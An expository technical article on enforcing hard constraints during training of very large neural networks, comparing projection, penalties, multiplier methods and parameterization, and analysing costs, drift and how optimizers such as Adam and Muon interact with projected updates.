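# Enforcing hard constraints on weight updates in very large neural networks

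## What it means to constrain a weight update

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of them sit in matrices, each of which multiplies the vector of numbers passing through one part of the network. Training is a step-by-step search for good weights. At each step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are bad. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update, the change made to the weights at that step.

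That change is the weight update. In plain gradient descent it is the gradient times a small negative number:

$$u_t = -\alpha \nabla f(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the vector of all weights at step $t$, $f$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Most optimizers also carry some memory from one step to the next, the optimizer state. Its usual content is momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths out the noise of single batches. Adam, long the default optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. Muon, a newer optimizer for very large models, keeps one, according to *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name.

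This procedure lets the weights take any values. A hard constraint requires them to satisfy a condition, exactly or within a stated tolerance, after every step or at the end of training. The weight settings that satisfy the condition form the feasible set. A soft constraint, or penalty, instead adds a term to the loss that increases it when the weights violate the condition. Training can still settle on a violation if doing so reduces the rest of the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

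### What a constraint can limit

Some constraints limit the weights themselves. For example, they may require every weight to lie between −1 and 1, or a matrix to have a spectral norm of at most 1, which means that it cannot lengthen any vector. Anyone who has the weights can check such a geometric constraint without running the network.

Other constraints limit the update. A developer may forbid movement along a direction $v$ that matters for some old skill, by requiring $v^\top u = 0$ for every update $u$, or may set a trust region, which caps the length of each step. Muon also constrains the update. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how it orthogonalizes the momentum for a weight matrix with Newton–Schulz iterations, a short series of matrix multiplications. The resulting update stretches all the directions it acts on by roughly the same factor. A limit on the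 size of each update need not limit their total. For example, 10,000 steps of length 0.01 can cover a distance of 100. Forbidding a fixed direction does constrain the total, because steps that never move along $v$ cannot add up to movement along $v$.

People outside the field usually think of constraints on behaviour, such as requiring the model to keep refusing certain requests or to keep its accuracy on an old task. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) expresses such a constraint using a separate function $\phi$, which scores how the network treats an input, with lower scores being better. An update $u$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + u$, and the average of $\phi$ for the updated network over all inputs of the relevant kind must not exceed a threshold $\delta$. In the paper's experiments, $\phi$ is one minus the accuracy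 on a task.

Geometric limits and limits on the update are formulas in $\theta$ or $u$, so they apply directly to weight space. The behavioural requirement is a formula in the network's outputs, which depend on the weights only through the whole network. A developer can run the model on test data to see whether one setting of the weights passes, but this checks only that setting. No equation describes the boundary between the settings that pass and those that fail, which makes it hard to find the nearest setting that passes. The test is also statistical, because it uses a finite sample to represent all the inputs the model will receive.

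One approach is to turn a requirement on behaviour into a limit on the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a connected region around the current weights in which every point provably meets the requirement, then keep all later updates inside it. If the starting weights meet the requirement, they form such a region by themselves, but it permits no updates. A large region is harder to find, and they call the exact search for the largest one intractable. Much of the difficulty of enforcing hard constraints on large models comes from this gap between the limits that are easy to state on weights and the behaviour that people want to protect.

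### Four ways to impose a limit

A problem with two weights is enough to compare the methods. Let the weights be $x$ and $y$, let the loss be $(x-2)^2 + (y-1)^2$, and require that $x + y \le 2$. Without the constraint, the best point is $(2, 1)$, where the loss is zero but $x + y = 3$, which violates the constraint.

Projection replaces a point outside the feasible set with the nearest point inside it. The shortest path back from $(2, 1)$ is perpendicular to the line $x + y = 2$, so it subtracts the same amount from both weights and ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$. The loss there is 0.5, the lowest the constraint permits. In training, the optimizer takes an ordinary step, projects the weights, and repeats. It can also project the update instead of the weights. At $(1, 1)$, which lies on the border, gradient descent would move in the direction $(2, 0)$. The part of this that points straight out of the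 feasible set is $(1, 1)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1, -1)$, a move along the border towards the constrained minimum at $(1.5, 0.5)$.

A single projection solved the problem here only because the loss is the squared distance from $(2, 1)$. The tutorial *Optimizing with constraints* gives an example where one projection is not enough. Both variables must lie between 0 and 1, the unconstrained optimum is $(1.5, 0.1)$, and the loss contains a term in which the two variables interact. Clipping the optimum to the permitted square gives $(1, 0.1)$, but the best permitted point is about $(1, 0.43)$, because the second variable should increase to compensate when the constraint lowers the first. So a developer has to project the weights repeatedly during training, rather than once at the end. Clipping to a box takes very little compute, but each projection onto other feasible sets can take a lot.

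A penalty leaves the weights free and changes the loss. Add $c\,(x+y-2)^2$ whenever the sum exceeds 2, and write $v$ for the violation that remains at the new optimum. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each weight comes down by $cv$ from its unconstrained value, so $v = 1 - 2cv$, which gives

$$v = \frac{1}{1+2c}.$$

The violation is 1/3 at $c = 1$ and 1/21 at $c = 10$, and no finite $c$ brings it to zero. Increasing $c$ also makes the loss curve more sharply across the border, where its curvature is $2 + 4c$, while the curvature along the border stays at 2. At $c = 10$, plain gradient descent therefore needs steps 21 times smaller than at $c = 0$ to stay stable.

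A cruder and very common penalty adds the constrained quantity itself, here $c\,(x+y)$, with a fixed coefficient. In this example $c = 1$ gives the right point, but finding that value requires solving the problem first. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that in other problems no coefficient works. They minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If the constraint is replaced with the penalty $c \sin x$, every $c$ below 1 sends $x$ to $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and every $c$ above 1 sends it to 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes the loss higher than it needs to be. This happens because the penalized loss is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The loss surfaces of neural networks curve in many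 different ways, and nobody can rule out this failure in advance.

Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues replicate a case in which half of a network's weights should be zero, and they need seven full runs to find an acceptable coefficient. Their other complaint, about accountability, applies directly to safety. Others can see when someone loosens a stated limit, but lowering a coefficient has the same effect and looks like routine tuning.

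The multiplier method penalizes violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during optimization. If each unit of $x + y$ above 2 adds $\lambda$ to the objective, the minimum is at $x = 2 - \lambda/2$ and $y = 1 - \lambda/2$, and the violation is $1 - \lambda$. The correct Lagrange multiplier is therefore 1, which gives $(1.5, 0.5)$ again. The computer finds it by raising $\lambda$ in proportion to the current violation, lowering it when there is slack, and never letting it fall below zero. If the weights settle fully between adjustments and each adjustment is half the violation, $\lambda$ goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and the violation halves every time. Letting billions of weights settle before each adjustment would take too long, so real primal-dual training updates the weights and $\lambda$ together, which can make both oscillate. Even when the method converges, the weights are outside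 the feasible set until the end.

The last approach is to parameterize the weights so that no parameter value can violate the limit. In the example, one could write $x = 1 + t$ and $y = 1 - t$ and train only $t$. The sum is then always 2, and the loss is lowest at $t = 1/2$, the same point as before. This confines the search to the border, which is harmless here because the answer lies on it. A smooth squashing function can similarly keep a weight between 0 and 1, though training slows near the edges. *Optimizing with constraints* works through a case where, at a value of 0.99, a gradient of −0.93 shrinks to about −0.01.

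For large models, developers use simpler constraints. They freeze some weights and train the rest, or they freeze a whole matrix and train an adapter beside it. The best-known adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to the frozen one. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 for it has about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The frozen matrix stays exactly the same, and the total change to the layer has rank 16 at most. Both properties are guaranteed, but neither constrains behaviour much, because a low-rank change can still be large and can still make the model answer requests it used to refuse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues accordingly class methods that update only a subset of the weights as heuristics, which often reduce forgetting but don't guarantee any limit on it.

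Which of the four methods a developer can use depends mostly on what the limit applies to. Ramirez and colleagues recommend direct enforcement, by projection or parameterization, when the feasible set has a structure that lets this be done with little computation, and multipliers for large networks when it has no such structure. This is sensible advice, but behavioural limits nearly always lack that structure, so they tend to be handled with multipliers, which tolerate violations during training.

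### Who wants hard limits

Developers who train a model from scratch want stability, because at large scale the loss sometimes jumps without warning, and a bad jump can waste days of work on thousands of processors. One known cause is growth in the attention logits, the raw scores that determine how strongly a language model relates one token, or piece of text, to another. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) introduces a clipping technique to counter this instability and reports that a one-trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

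People who retrain a finished model worry instead that training on new material will wipe out old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Safety training can be lost in the same way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, quickly erodes a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. A developer can test the model again after every update, but full testing is slow and expensive, and a guarantee in advance would make much of it unnecessary. Such a guarantee would offer limited protection against misuse, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them without the constraint.

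Many quantities don't need a hard limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is often more natural for a mild preference, or for a rough proxy with no obvious threshold, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial.

### The size of the problem

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral previewed in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, in this case 52 billion, but all of them must be stored. In the usual 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per weight, one copy of the weights fills 2.1 terabytes, more than 26 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. Training also needs memory for the gradient, which has one value per weight, for at least one more value per weight if the optimizer is Muon, and for the intermediate results of the computation.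 Kimi K3, a larger open model that Kimi announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on its training, puts one copy of its weights at 5.56 terabytes and everything the training system has to manage at tens of terabytes.

No single processor can hold all of this, so developers split the weights and the optimizer state into pieces and give each processor a share, which is called sharding. They can split individual matrices, so that one processor has some rows and another has the next ones, or split the network between layers, so that each group of processors has several consecutive layers. Different groups can also work on different batches of data at the same time and then combine their gradients. Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors to train Mistral Large 4, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Whenever a computation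 needs numbers stored on another processor, they must be sent over a network, and processors may sit idle until they arrive.

When weights are sharded across processors, some constraints are much harder to enforce than others. Each processor can clip its own weights to a box without communicating with the others. Capping the length of the whole weight vector takes little more, since each processor sums the squares of its own weights and exchanges only that number. The spectral norm of a matrix, or its orthogonality, depends on all the entries, so a processor that holds only a few rows can't compute it alone. *Motif 3* lists the orthogonalization of sharded matrices among the main engineering problems of using Muon at scale. In an earlier scheme, every participating processor rebuilt each full matrix and repeated the same calculation. The Motif developers instead assign each matrix to a single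 processor.

There is less evidence on hard constraints for larger models. Mathematical analysis of projection and multipliers applies at any size, but its assumptions often fail for real networks. Formal proofs that an update is safe come from much smaller problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues work with the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, hate-speech classification and the adaptation of a model to further languages. Controlled experiments, which compare training with and without a constraint, cover larger problems. For multipliers, Ramirez and colleagues cite sparse networks trained on ImageNet photographs and safety thresholds in language-model alignment as the large-scale cases. Only developers' reports on their own training runs cover models with trillions of parameters. The largest here is Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, for which SemiAnalysis' *Inference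 Dashboard / Model* lists a variant of Muon that separately treats each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer. This is evidence about the shape of updates, not about whether refusals survive retraining. Developers also rarely repeat a run of this size without the constraint, so it can show that training went well with the constraint but seldom that the constraint was the reason.

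## Theory: why projection gets expensive and inexact as models grow

Size alone does not make projection hard. For some feasible sets a formula gives the nearest permitted point directly, and it works for a trillion weights just as it does for two. If every weight must lie between $-c$ and $c$, the computer clips each weight separately. If the weight vector may be no longer than $r$, it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. A half-space limits one weighted sum of the weights, $a^\top\theta \le b$, and the shortest way back into it runs along $a$:

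$$P_{\text{box}}(\theta)_i = \max(-c, \min(\theta_i, c)), \qquad P_{\text{ball}}(\theta) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\|\theta\|}\right)\theta, \qquad P_{\text{half}}(\theta) = \theta - \frac{\max(0,\, a^\top\theta - b)}{\|a\|^2}\, a.$$

Each formula uses every weight only a few times, so the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, $d$. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (Combettes and Pokutta, 2021) gives this linear complexity for the box and the ball. For the 1.05 trillion weights of Mistral Large 4, measuring the length and rescaling takes about 3 trillion operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each active weight, or 0.3 trillion per token for a model with 52 billion active weights. The projection therefore takes about as many operations as training on ten more tokens, while a batch contains millions of tokens.

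The shape of the set matters more. Suppose the limit applies to the sum of the cubes of the weights' absolute values. Combettes and Pokutta know of no projection method specific to this set, so they use a general one that replaces the curved boundary with a flat approximation, projects, and repeats. Each round still takes work proportional to $d$, but the bound on the distance from the true projection shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so guaranteeing ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Every training step then contains a second optimization problem. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) describes projection as computationally demanding or analytically intractable for most constraints.

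### The memory cost of protected directions

Let the columns of $U$ be $k$ forbidden directions, written as mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The textbook projector for an update is the matrix $P = I - UU^\top$, which has $d^2$ entries for a model with $d$ weights. For 7 billion weights, that is $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or 98 exabytes in 16-bit precision. For 1.05 trillion weights, it is about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$.

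Nobody has to build this matrix, because

$$Pu = u - U(U^\top u).$$

The computer takes the inner product of the update with each direction (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results) and subtracts that multiple of the direction. This takes about $4kd$ operations, and only $U$ has to be in memory. But each column of $U$ is as long as the whole weight vector, which takes 2.1 terabytes for Mistral Large 4. A hundred directions take 210 terabytes, or 55 gigabytes on each of the 3,800 processors that Mistral reports. Communication is a smaller problem, since the processors exchange only $k$ partial sums.

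The number of directions a developer needs depends on what each direction represents. Every example of an old skill has its own gradient, so protecting a thousand examples individually would take up to a thousand directions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, instead compute one averaged gradient for each general ability they want to keep during safety training. Their main experiments on a 7-billion-weight model use two averaged gradients, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, which together take up about 28 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Averaging saves memory but protects examples less precisely, because an update can leave the average loss unchanged while raising the loss on some examples and lowering it on others.

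Adapters reduce the problem further, because a direction needs entries only for the weights being trained. In *Beyond Retention*, Meng (2026) considers older projection methods infeasible for large language models because of the matrices they require, and projects only the LoRA weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Projecting one layer at a time

The structure of a linear layer allows a much cheaper projector. Such a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, giving $y = Wx$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$. Over a whole batch it is

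$$G = \sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top,$$

so every row of $G$ is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. To protect old behaviour, one can therefore work with directions in the space of inputs, which has $n$ dimensions, rather than in the space of weights, which has $mn$.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) states the condition. Run the model on reasoning data, record the inputs that reach the layer, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $H$. An update $\Delta W$ changes the layer's outputs on those inputs by $H\Delta W^\top$, so the outputs stay the same when

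$$H\,\Delta W^\top = 0.$$

Replacing $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W(I - VV^\top)$, where the columns of $V$ form an orthonormal basis for the span of the recorded inputs, keeps the matrix's outputs on those inputs unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the projector $I - VV^\top$ has 16.8 million entries and takes 34 megabytes. A general projector for the same 16.8 million weights would take over 560 terabytes. The query, key and value matrices in an attention layer all receive the same input, so they can share one projector.

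This condition is also exact for updates of any size, and as long as the recorded inputs stay the same, the sum of permitted updates is also permitted. If the updates to every linear layer satisfy it and the rest of the network stays frozen, the first layer's outputs on the recorded tokens do not change, so the second layer's inputs do not change either, and so on through the last layer. The network's outputs on the recorded tokens therefore stay the same however long training runs, though its outputs on other tokens can change.

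Requiring a layer's outputs on recorded inputs to stay exactly the same may prevent the layer from learning. If the layer has 4,096 input dimensions, more than 4,096 recorded tokens will usually span all of them, and then the only permitted update is zero. A developer has to leave some directions unprotected, normally those in which the recorded inputs have only small components. The outputs on those inputs can then change slightly, and small changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones.

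Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, argue that the layerwise condition is stricter than it needs to be, because a layer's outputs can change without affecting the loss on old tasks. They measure the effect on that loss with its curvature. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights and the old loss was at a minimum, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_{\text{cap}}\,\Delta,$$

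where $H_{\text{cap}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Real models rarely sit at a minimum, so the method uses a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which does not require one. Ikram and colleagues prove that every update to a layer that satisfies the layerwise condition also leaves this second-order estimate at zero, while the reverse need not hold. Their projector removes the directions of highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and keeps the rest.

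A full curvature matrix again has $d^2$ entries. *CrispEdit* approximates it layer by layer, combining one $n \times n$ and one $m \times m$ matrix, with 33.6 million entries in total for the layer above. It rotates the gradient into the axes of these matrices, sets the high-curvature entries to zero and rotates back. With the curvature computed in advance, 3,000 edits take six minutes on a single Nvidia A40 processor. This makes projection practical and leaves more directions available for learning, but the constraint is no longer hard, because the remaining directions have some curvature and the curvature matrix is itself an approximation.

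### Limits on singular values

Layerwise geometric constraints can also require a lot of computation. One example is requiring a matrix to have a spectral norm of at most $s$. The standard way to compute the projection uses a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, the product of a rotation, a stretch by the singular values along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) gives the projection, which replaces every singular value above $s$ with $s$ and leaves the others unchanged.

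According to Combettes and Pokutta, decomposing an $m \times n$ matrix takes on the order of $mn\min(m,n) + \min(m,n)^3$ operations. With the constants of the standard algorithms, an $n \times n$ matrix takes about $20n^3$ operations, or 1.4 trillion at $n = 4{,}096$. Doubling $n$ quadruples the number of weights but multiplies the number of operations by eight. This projection therefore takes more computation per weight as layers get wider, whereas projection onto a box or a ball does not.

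One alternative is a linear minimization oracle. For a given matrix, it returns the point of the feasible set that goes furthest in the opposite direction. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm gives it the gradient and moves the weights part of the way towards the point it returns. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the weights never leave it and the algorithm needs no projection. How much this saves depends on the set:

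| Limit on an $n \times n$ matrix | Projection | Linear minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each entry | order $n^2$ | order $n^2$ |
| Sum of the singular values | order $n^3$ | at most order $n^2\log n$, times a factor that grows with the accuracy |
| Largest singular value | order $n^3$ | order $n^3$ |

When the constraint bounds the sum of the singular values, the oracle needs only the top pair of singular vectors, and Combettes and Pokutta call this set probably the most popular example of linear minimization's advantage over projection. For the spectral norm the advantage mostly disappears, because the oracle returns $-sUV^\top$ and so needs all the singular vectors. It should still be no slower than projection. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) proves that, for every bounded, closed convex set, one projection and one multiplication by a number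 are enough to carry out linear minimization to high precision. The method projects a point very far away in the chosen direction, since the nearest point of the set is then almost the furthest point in that direction.

Newton–Schulz iteration approximates $UV^\top$ without any decomposition. Its simplest version first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X.$$

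Each round of the Newton–Schulz iteration leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $1.5\sigma - 0.5\sigma^3$. Over four rounds, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A value of 0.01 grows by only about half in each round and is still below 0.08 after five. The result is therefore inexact, mainly in directions where the original matrix had small singular values. Each round takes two matrix products of $2n^3$ operations each, so five rounds take $20n^3$, about as many as the singular value decomposition. The iteration is faster because hardware runs large matrix products at close to its peak rate but is much slower at the long chain of dependent steps in a decomposition. Pethick notes that two such approximations can be combined into an approximate projection.

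Projection is harder when a matrix has to satisfy several limits at once. Pethick wants to cap both the spectral norm and the length of every row for some matrices. There are formulas for the projection and the oracle under either cap alone, but not under both. Clipping the singular values and then the rows gives a matrix that satisfies both caps, because shortening rows cannot increase the spectral norm, but it may not be the nearest such matrix. This is a good compromise for a developer who cares about the limit, because the approximation affects the quality of the step while the constraint still holds exactly. Manifold optimizers for pretraining rely on similar shortcuts.

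### Behavioural limits and the drift they leave

A limit on behaviour has the form $g(\theta) \le 0$, where $g$ might be the loss on safety data minus the highest acceptable value. No formula gives the nearest point of this set. For a small update $u$, however, the gradient $a = \nabla g(\theta)$ predicts the result:

$$g(\theta + u) \approx g(\theta) + a^\top u.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most zero puts $u$ in a half-space. If the optimizer proposes the update $u_0$, the nearest update that meets the linearized limit is

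$$u = u_0 - \frac{\max\!\left(0,\; g(\theta) + a^\top u_0\right)}{\|a\|^2}\, a.$$

With $k$ limits, let the gradients $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the rows of a matrix $A$ and collect the values $g_i(\theta)$ in a vector $g$. The nearest update is now $u = u_0 - A^\top\lambda$, where $\lambda$ solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^\top (AA^\top)\lambda - \lambda^\top(g + Au_0).$$

This is a quadratic program with only $k$ unknowns, whatever the size of the model. Projecting for one limit at a time can give a different result. For example, if $u_0 = (1, 2)$ and the limits are $u_1 \le 0$ and $u_1 + u_2 \le 0$, projecting for the first limit and then the second gives $(-1, 1)$. The quadratic program gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which also satisfies both limits and is closer to $u_0$.

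Solving the program takes almost no time when $k$ is ten. Filling in $A$ takes much more computation and memory, because each limit needs its own forward and backward pass through the model on its own data, and each gradient takes as much memory as a copy of the weights. A matrix-free solver avoids storing $A$ by computing products with it as needed, but this requires further passes. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* combines such a solver with the null-space method, an alternative to projection that also handles general constraints.

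Sun and colleagues simplify the problem by requiring $a_i^\top u = 0$ for every reference loss. This lets them subtract the forbidden components directly, without a quadratic program, but it also removes movement that would have improved the old abilities. To save more computation, they recompute the gradients only every 5 steps in one kind of training and every 30 in another. Even so, a run that took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection took 2 hours 56 minutes with it. The run with projection processed only 11 per cent more input tokens, so much of the extra time probably went into handling the gradients rather than reading reference data. Mixing in old data, the usual alternative, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

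The linear prediction is wrong by an amount that depends on curvature. Suppose the gradient of $g$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move. Then

$$g(\theta + u) \le g(\theta) + a^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}L\|u\|^2.$$

A projected update makes the middle term zero, but a step of length $s$ can still raise $g$ by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}Ls^2$. With $L = 10$ and $s = 0.01$, this bound is 0.0005 per step, or 5 over 10,000 steps. If $g$ is a language model's average loss per token, which is often around 2, a bound of 5 is too loose to be useful. Making each step a tenth as long cuts the bound per step by a factor of 100, but covering the same distance takes ten times as many steps, so the total bound falls only to 0.5.

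The true drift is probably much smaller than the bound. Ikram and colleagues cite findings that the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others, whereas $L$ must be large enough for the sharpest direction. But no practical method gives a tight value of $L$ for a large network, so a developer cannot guarantee that the drift is small. The linear condition is also unreliable close to a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient is nearly zero and its direction is mostly noise from the sample of data. Nearly all the damage there comes from the curvature term, which the condition leaves out.

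Much of the accumulation is avoidable, because it arises when the method requires $a^\top u = 0$ without using the current value of $g$. The half-space formula includes $g(\theta)$, so a violation left by one step tightens the limit on the next. The violation after any step is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Ls^2$, which is 0.0005 in the example, regardless of the number of steps. This bound requires an accurate value of $g$ at every step and a gradient large enough for a step of length $s$ to undo the last violation. In the example, a gradient of length 0.05 suffices. An estimate of $g$ from a small batch may well have an error larger than 0.0005, and that error then determines how closely the constraint can be enforced.

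Reusing old gradients adds another error. In one test on a 7-billion-weight model, Sun and colleagues never updated the protected directions, and the score on factual questions fell from 3.33 to 1.50, about as low as without projection (1.57). When they recomputed the directions every five steps, the score stayed at 3.35.

### How the optimizer undoes a projection

So far we have assumed that the projected update is applied directly to the weights. Many methods instead project the gradient and then pass it to Adam, which changes it again. Let the protected direction be $(1, 1)$ and the gradient $(3, 1)$. Removing the component along $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$, whose inner product with $(1, 1)$ is zero. Adam then divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. If this leaves the first coordinate unchanged and shrinks the second to a quarter, the result is $(1, -0.25)$. Its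 inner product with $(1, 1)$ is 0.75, so the angle between them is 59 degrees instead of 90.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports this failure in reinforcement learning. Agents that learned three games in sequence with projected gradients and Adam forgot the earlier games. The same failure could also occur in later methods. Meng, for example, describes the projection as a safety guarantee but passes the projected gradient to a standard optimizer such as AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

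A second mechanism affects methods that only weaken the forbidden component. If a method removes a share $\alpha$ of it, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size in that direction is also scaled by $1 - \alpha$. Adam divides by this estimate, so the effective learning rate in that direction grows by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. If the direction coincides with a single weight, this growth cancels the weakening and the protection disappears. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this inflation in a model with 256 million weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the inflation was 2.14, against a predicted 2, and the predictions held to within 8 per cent across eight values of $\alpha$. In a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA, the measured inflation was 1.62.

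Hu and colleagues trained the smaller model on eight domains in sequence and measured forgetting by how far results on earlier domains fell from their best. Forgetting was 12.6 without protection and 11.0 when the projected gradient went into both of Adam's running averages. It fell to 9.1 when the projected gradient went only into the momentum and the original gradient set the step size. Adjusting the step size by hand to match closed about 80 per cent of this gap, which is good evidence that the step size was the main cause.

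On a harder sequence, where new gradients overlapped heavily with the protected directions, ordinary projection scored 12.5 to 12.8, compared with 13.2 without protection (lower is better). The same repair at fixed strength scored 14.1, worse than no protection. Only a version that weakens the projection as the overlap grows reached 9.4. It never removes more than half of the forbidden component, and it removes least where the new task conflicts most with the old ones. This makes it a soft constraint, though that may be sensible for average performance.

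Other evidence suggests that the leak can be small. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much of a suppressed direction came back under AdamW at 196 places in a LoRA-trained network. At the worst of them, the component along that direction was 6.1% of the length of the total change. This is probably because, when a direction involves thousands of weights, Adam's rescaling raises the inner product at some and lowers it at others, so the errors largely cancel unless the scaling is correlated with the direction. The example with two weights has too few for this to happen. The size of the leak still depends on the scaling factors, so a hard constraint cannot rely on it being small.

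Momentum causes less trouble while the protected directions stay fixed, because an average of projected gradients is still a projected gradient, as *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out. The paper claims only to suppress the main part of the interference, and leaves errors from Adam's rescaling and from finite steps. When a method replaces the protected directions during training, the momentum still contains movement along the new ones. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, the steps that follow add up to nine times this leftover component. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also moves them along protected directions unless the projection comes after it.

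The remedy is to project the final update, after momentum, rescaling and weight decay. In the example, this turns $(1, -0.25)$ into $(0.625, -0.625)$, which is again perpendicular to $(1, 1)$. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* uses this order and reports strong results on its reinforcement learning tasks. However, projecting only at the end can raise the new task's loss. If Adam instead scales the original gradient $(3, 1)$ to $(0.3, 1)$, the final projection gives $(-0.35, 0.35)$, and a step against this vector raises the loss. Projecting both before and after the rescaling gives $(0.55, -0.55)$, and a step against that lowers it. Without momentum, projecting twice never raises the new task's loss to first order.

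One can also build the optimizer's rescaling into the definition of "nearest". In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) derive the projection and the rescaled step together using the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the network's predictions. They tested the method on variants of the MNIST and CIFAR image datasets.

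With Muon, whether a constraint still holds after orthogonalization depends on the type of projector. Each Newton–Schulz round multiplies $X$ from the left by a matrix built from $XX^\top$, so if $XV = 0$ before the round, it is still zero afterwards. In exact arithmetic, the constraint imposed by a layerwise projector for old inputs therefore still holds. A constraint on a general direction that spreads over the entries of the matrix may not. For a layerwise projector, projecting once more at the end takes little compute and removes rounding errors.

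### Projecting only once

If each projection is expensive, a developer might prefer to do a single one when training ends. Deng, Kalan and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection*, prove that this can work for nonconvex losses, which are the kind that neural networks have. Their algorithm lets the weights leave the feasible set during training and penalizes them for it. Starting from the current point $x_t$, each outer round approximately minimizes

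$$f(z) + p(g(z)) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|z - x_t\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the loss and $p$ the penalty. The last term keeps $z$ near $x_t$, and $\beta$ is large enough to make the whole expression convex. Inside the loop the algorithm projects only onto a ball. At the end it picks the result of one round at random and projects it onto the feasible set.

When the constraint function is convex and the loss is smooth, the output satisfies the constraint exactly. With probability at least 2/3, it is also nearly stationary, meaning that another projected gradient step would hardly move it. Reaching a tolerance $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many. Training without a constraint has the same exponent. When the constraint function is smooth but not convex, the output still satisfies the constraint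 exactly, and with the same probability it lies close to a point that nearly meets the conditions for a constrained optimum.

The second result makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the algorithm can evaluate $g$ and its gradient exactly. The second is that wherever the weights violate the constraint in the region the algorithm searches, some direction reduces the violation at no less than a fixed rate. Deep networks have many points where the second assumption fails, and it can fail even in a tiny network. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 w_2 x$ and must satisfy $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 \le 0.1$. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ the left-hand side is 1, which violates the limit, but its gradient is zero, so no direction reduces the violation at first order.

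The theorems also count the final projection as a single operation, however much computation it takes, and Deng and colleagues state that they do not assume an efficient way to carry it out for a general nonconvex set. When the constraint is a limit on a language model's behaviour, that operation means finding the nearest weights that satisfy the limit, which is the same problem that made projection impractical.

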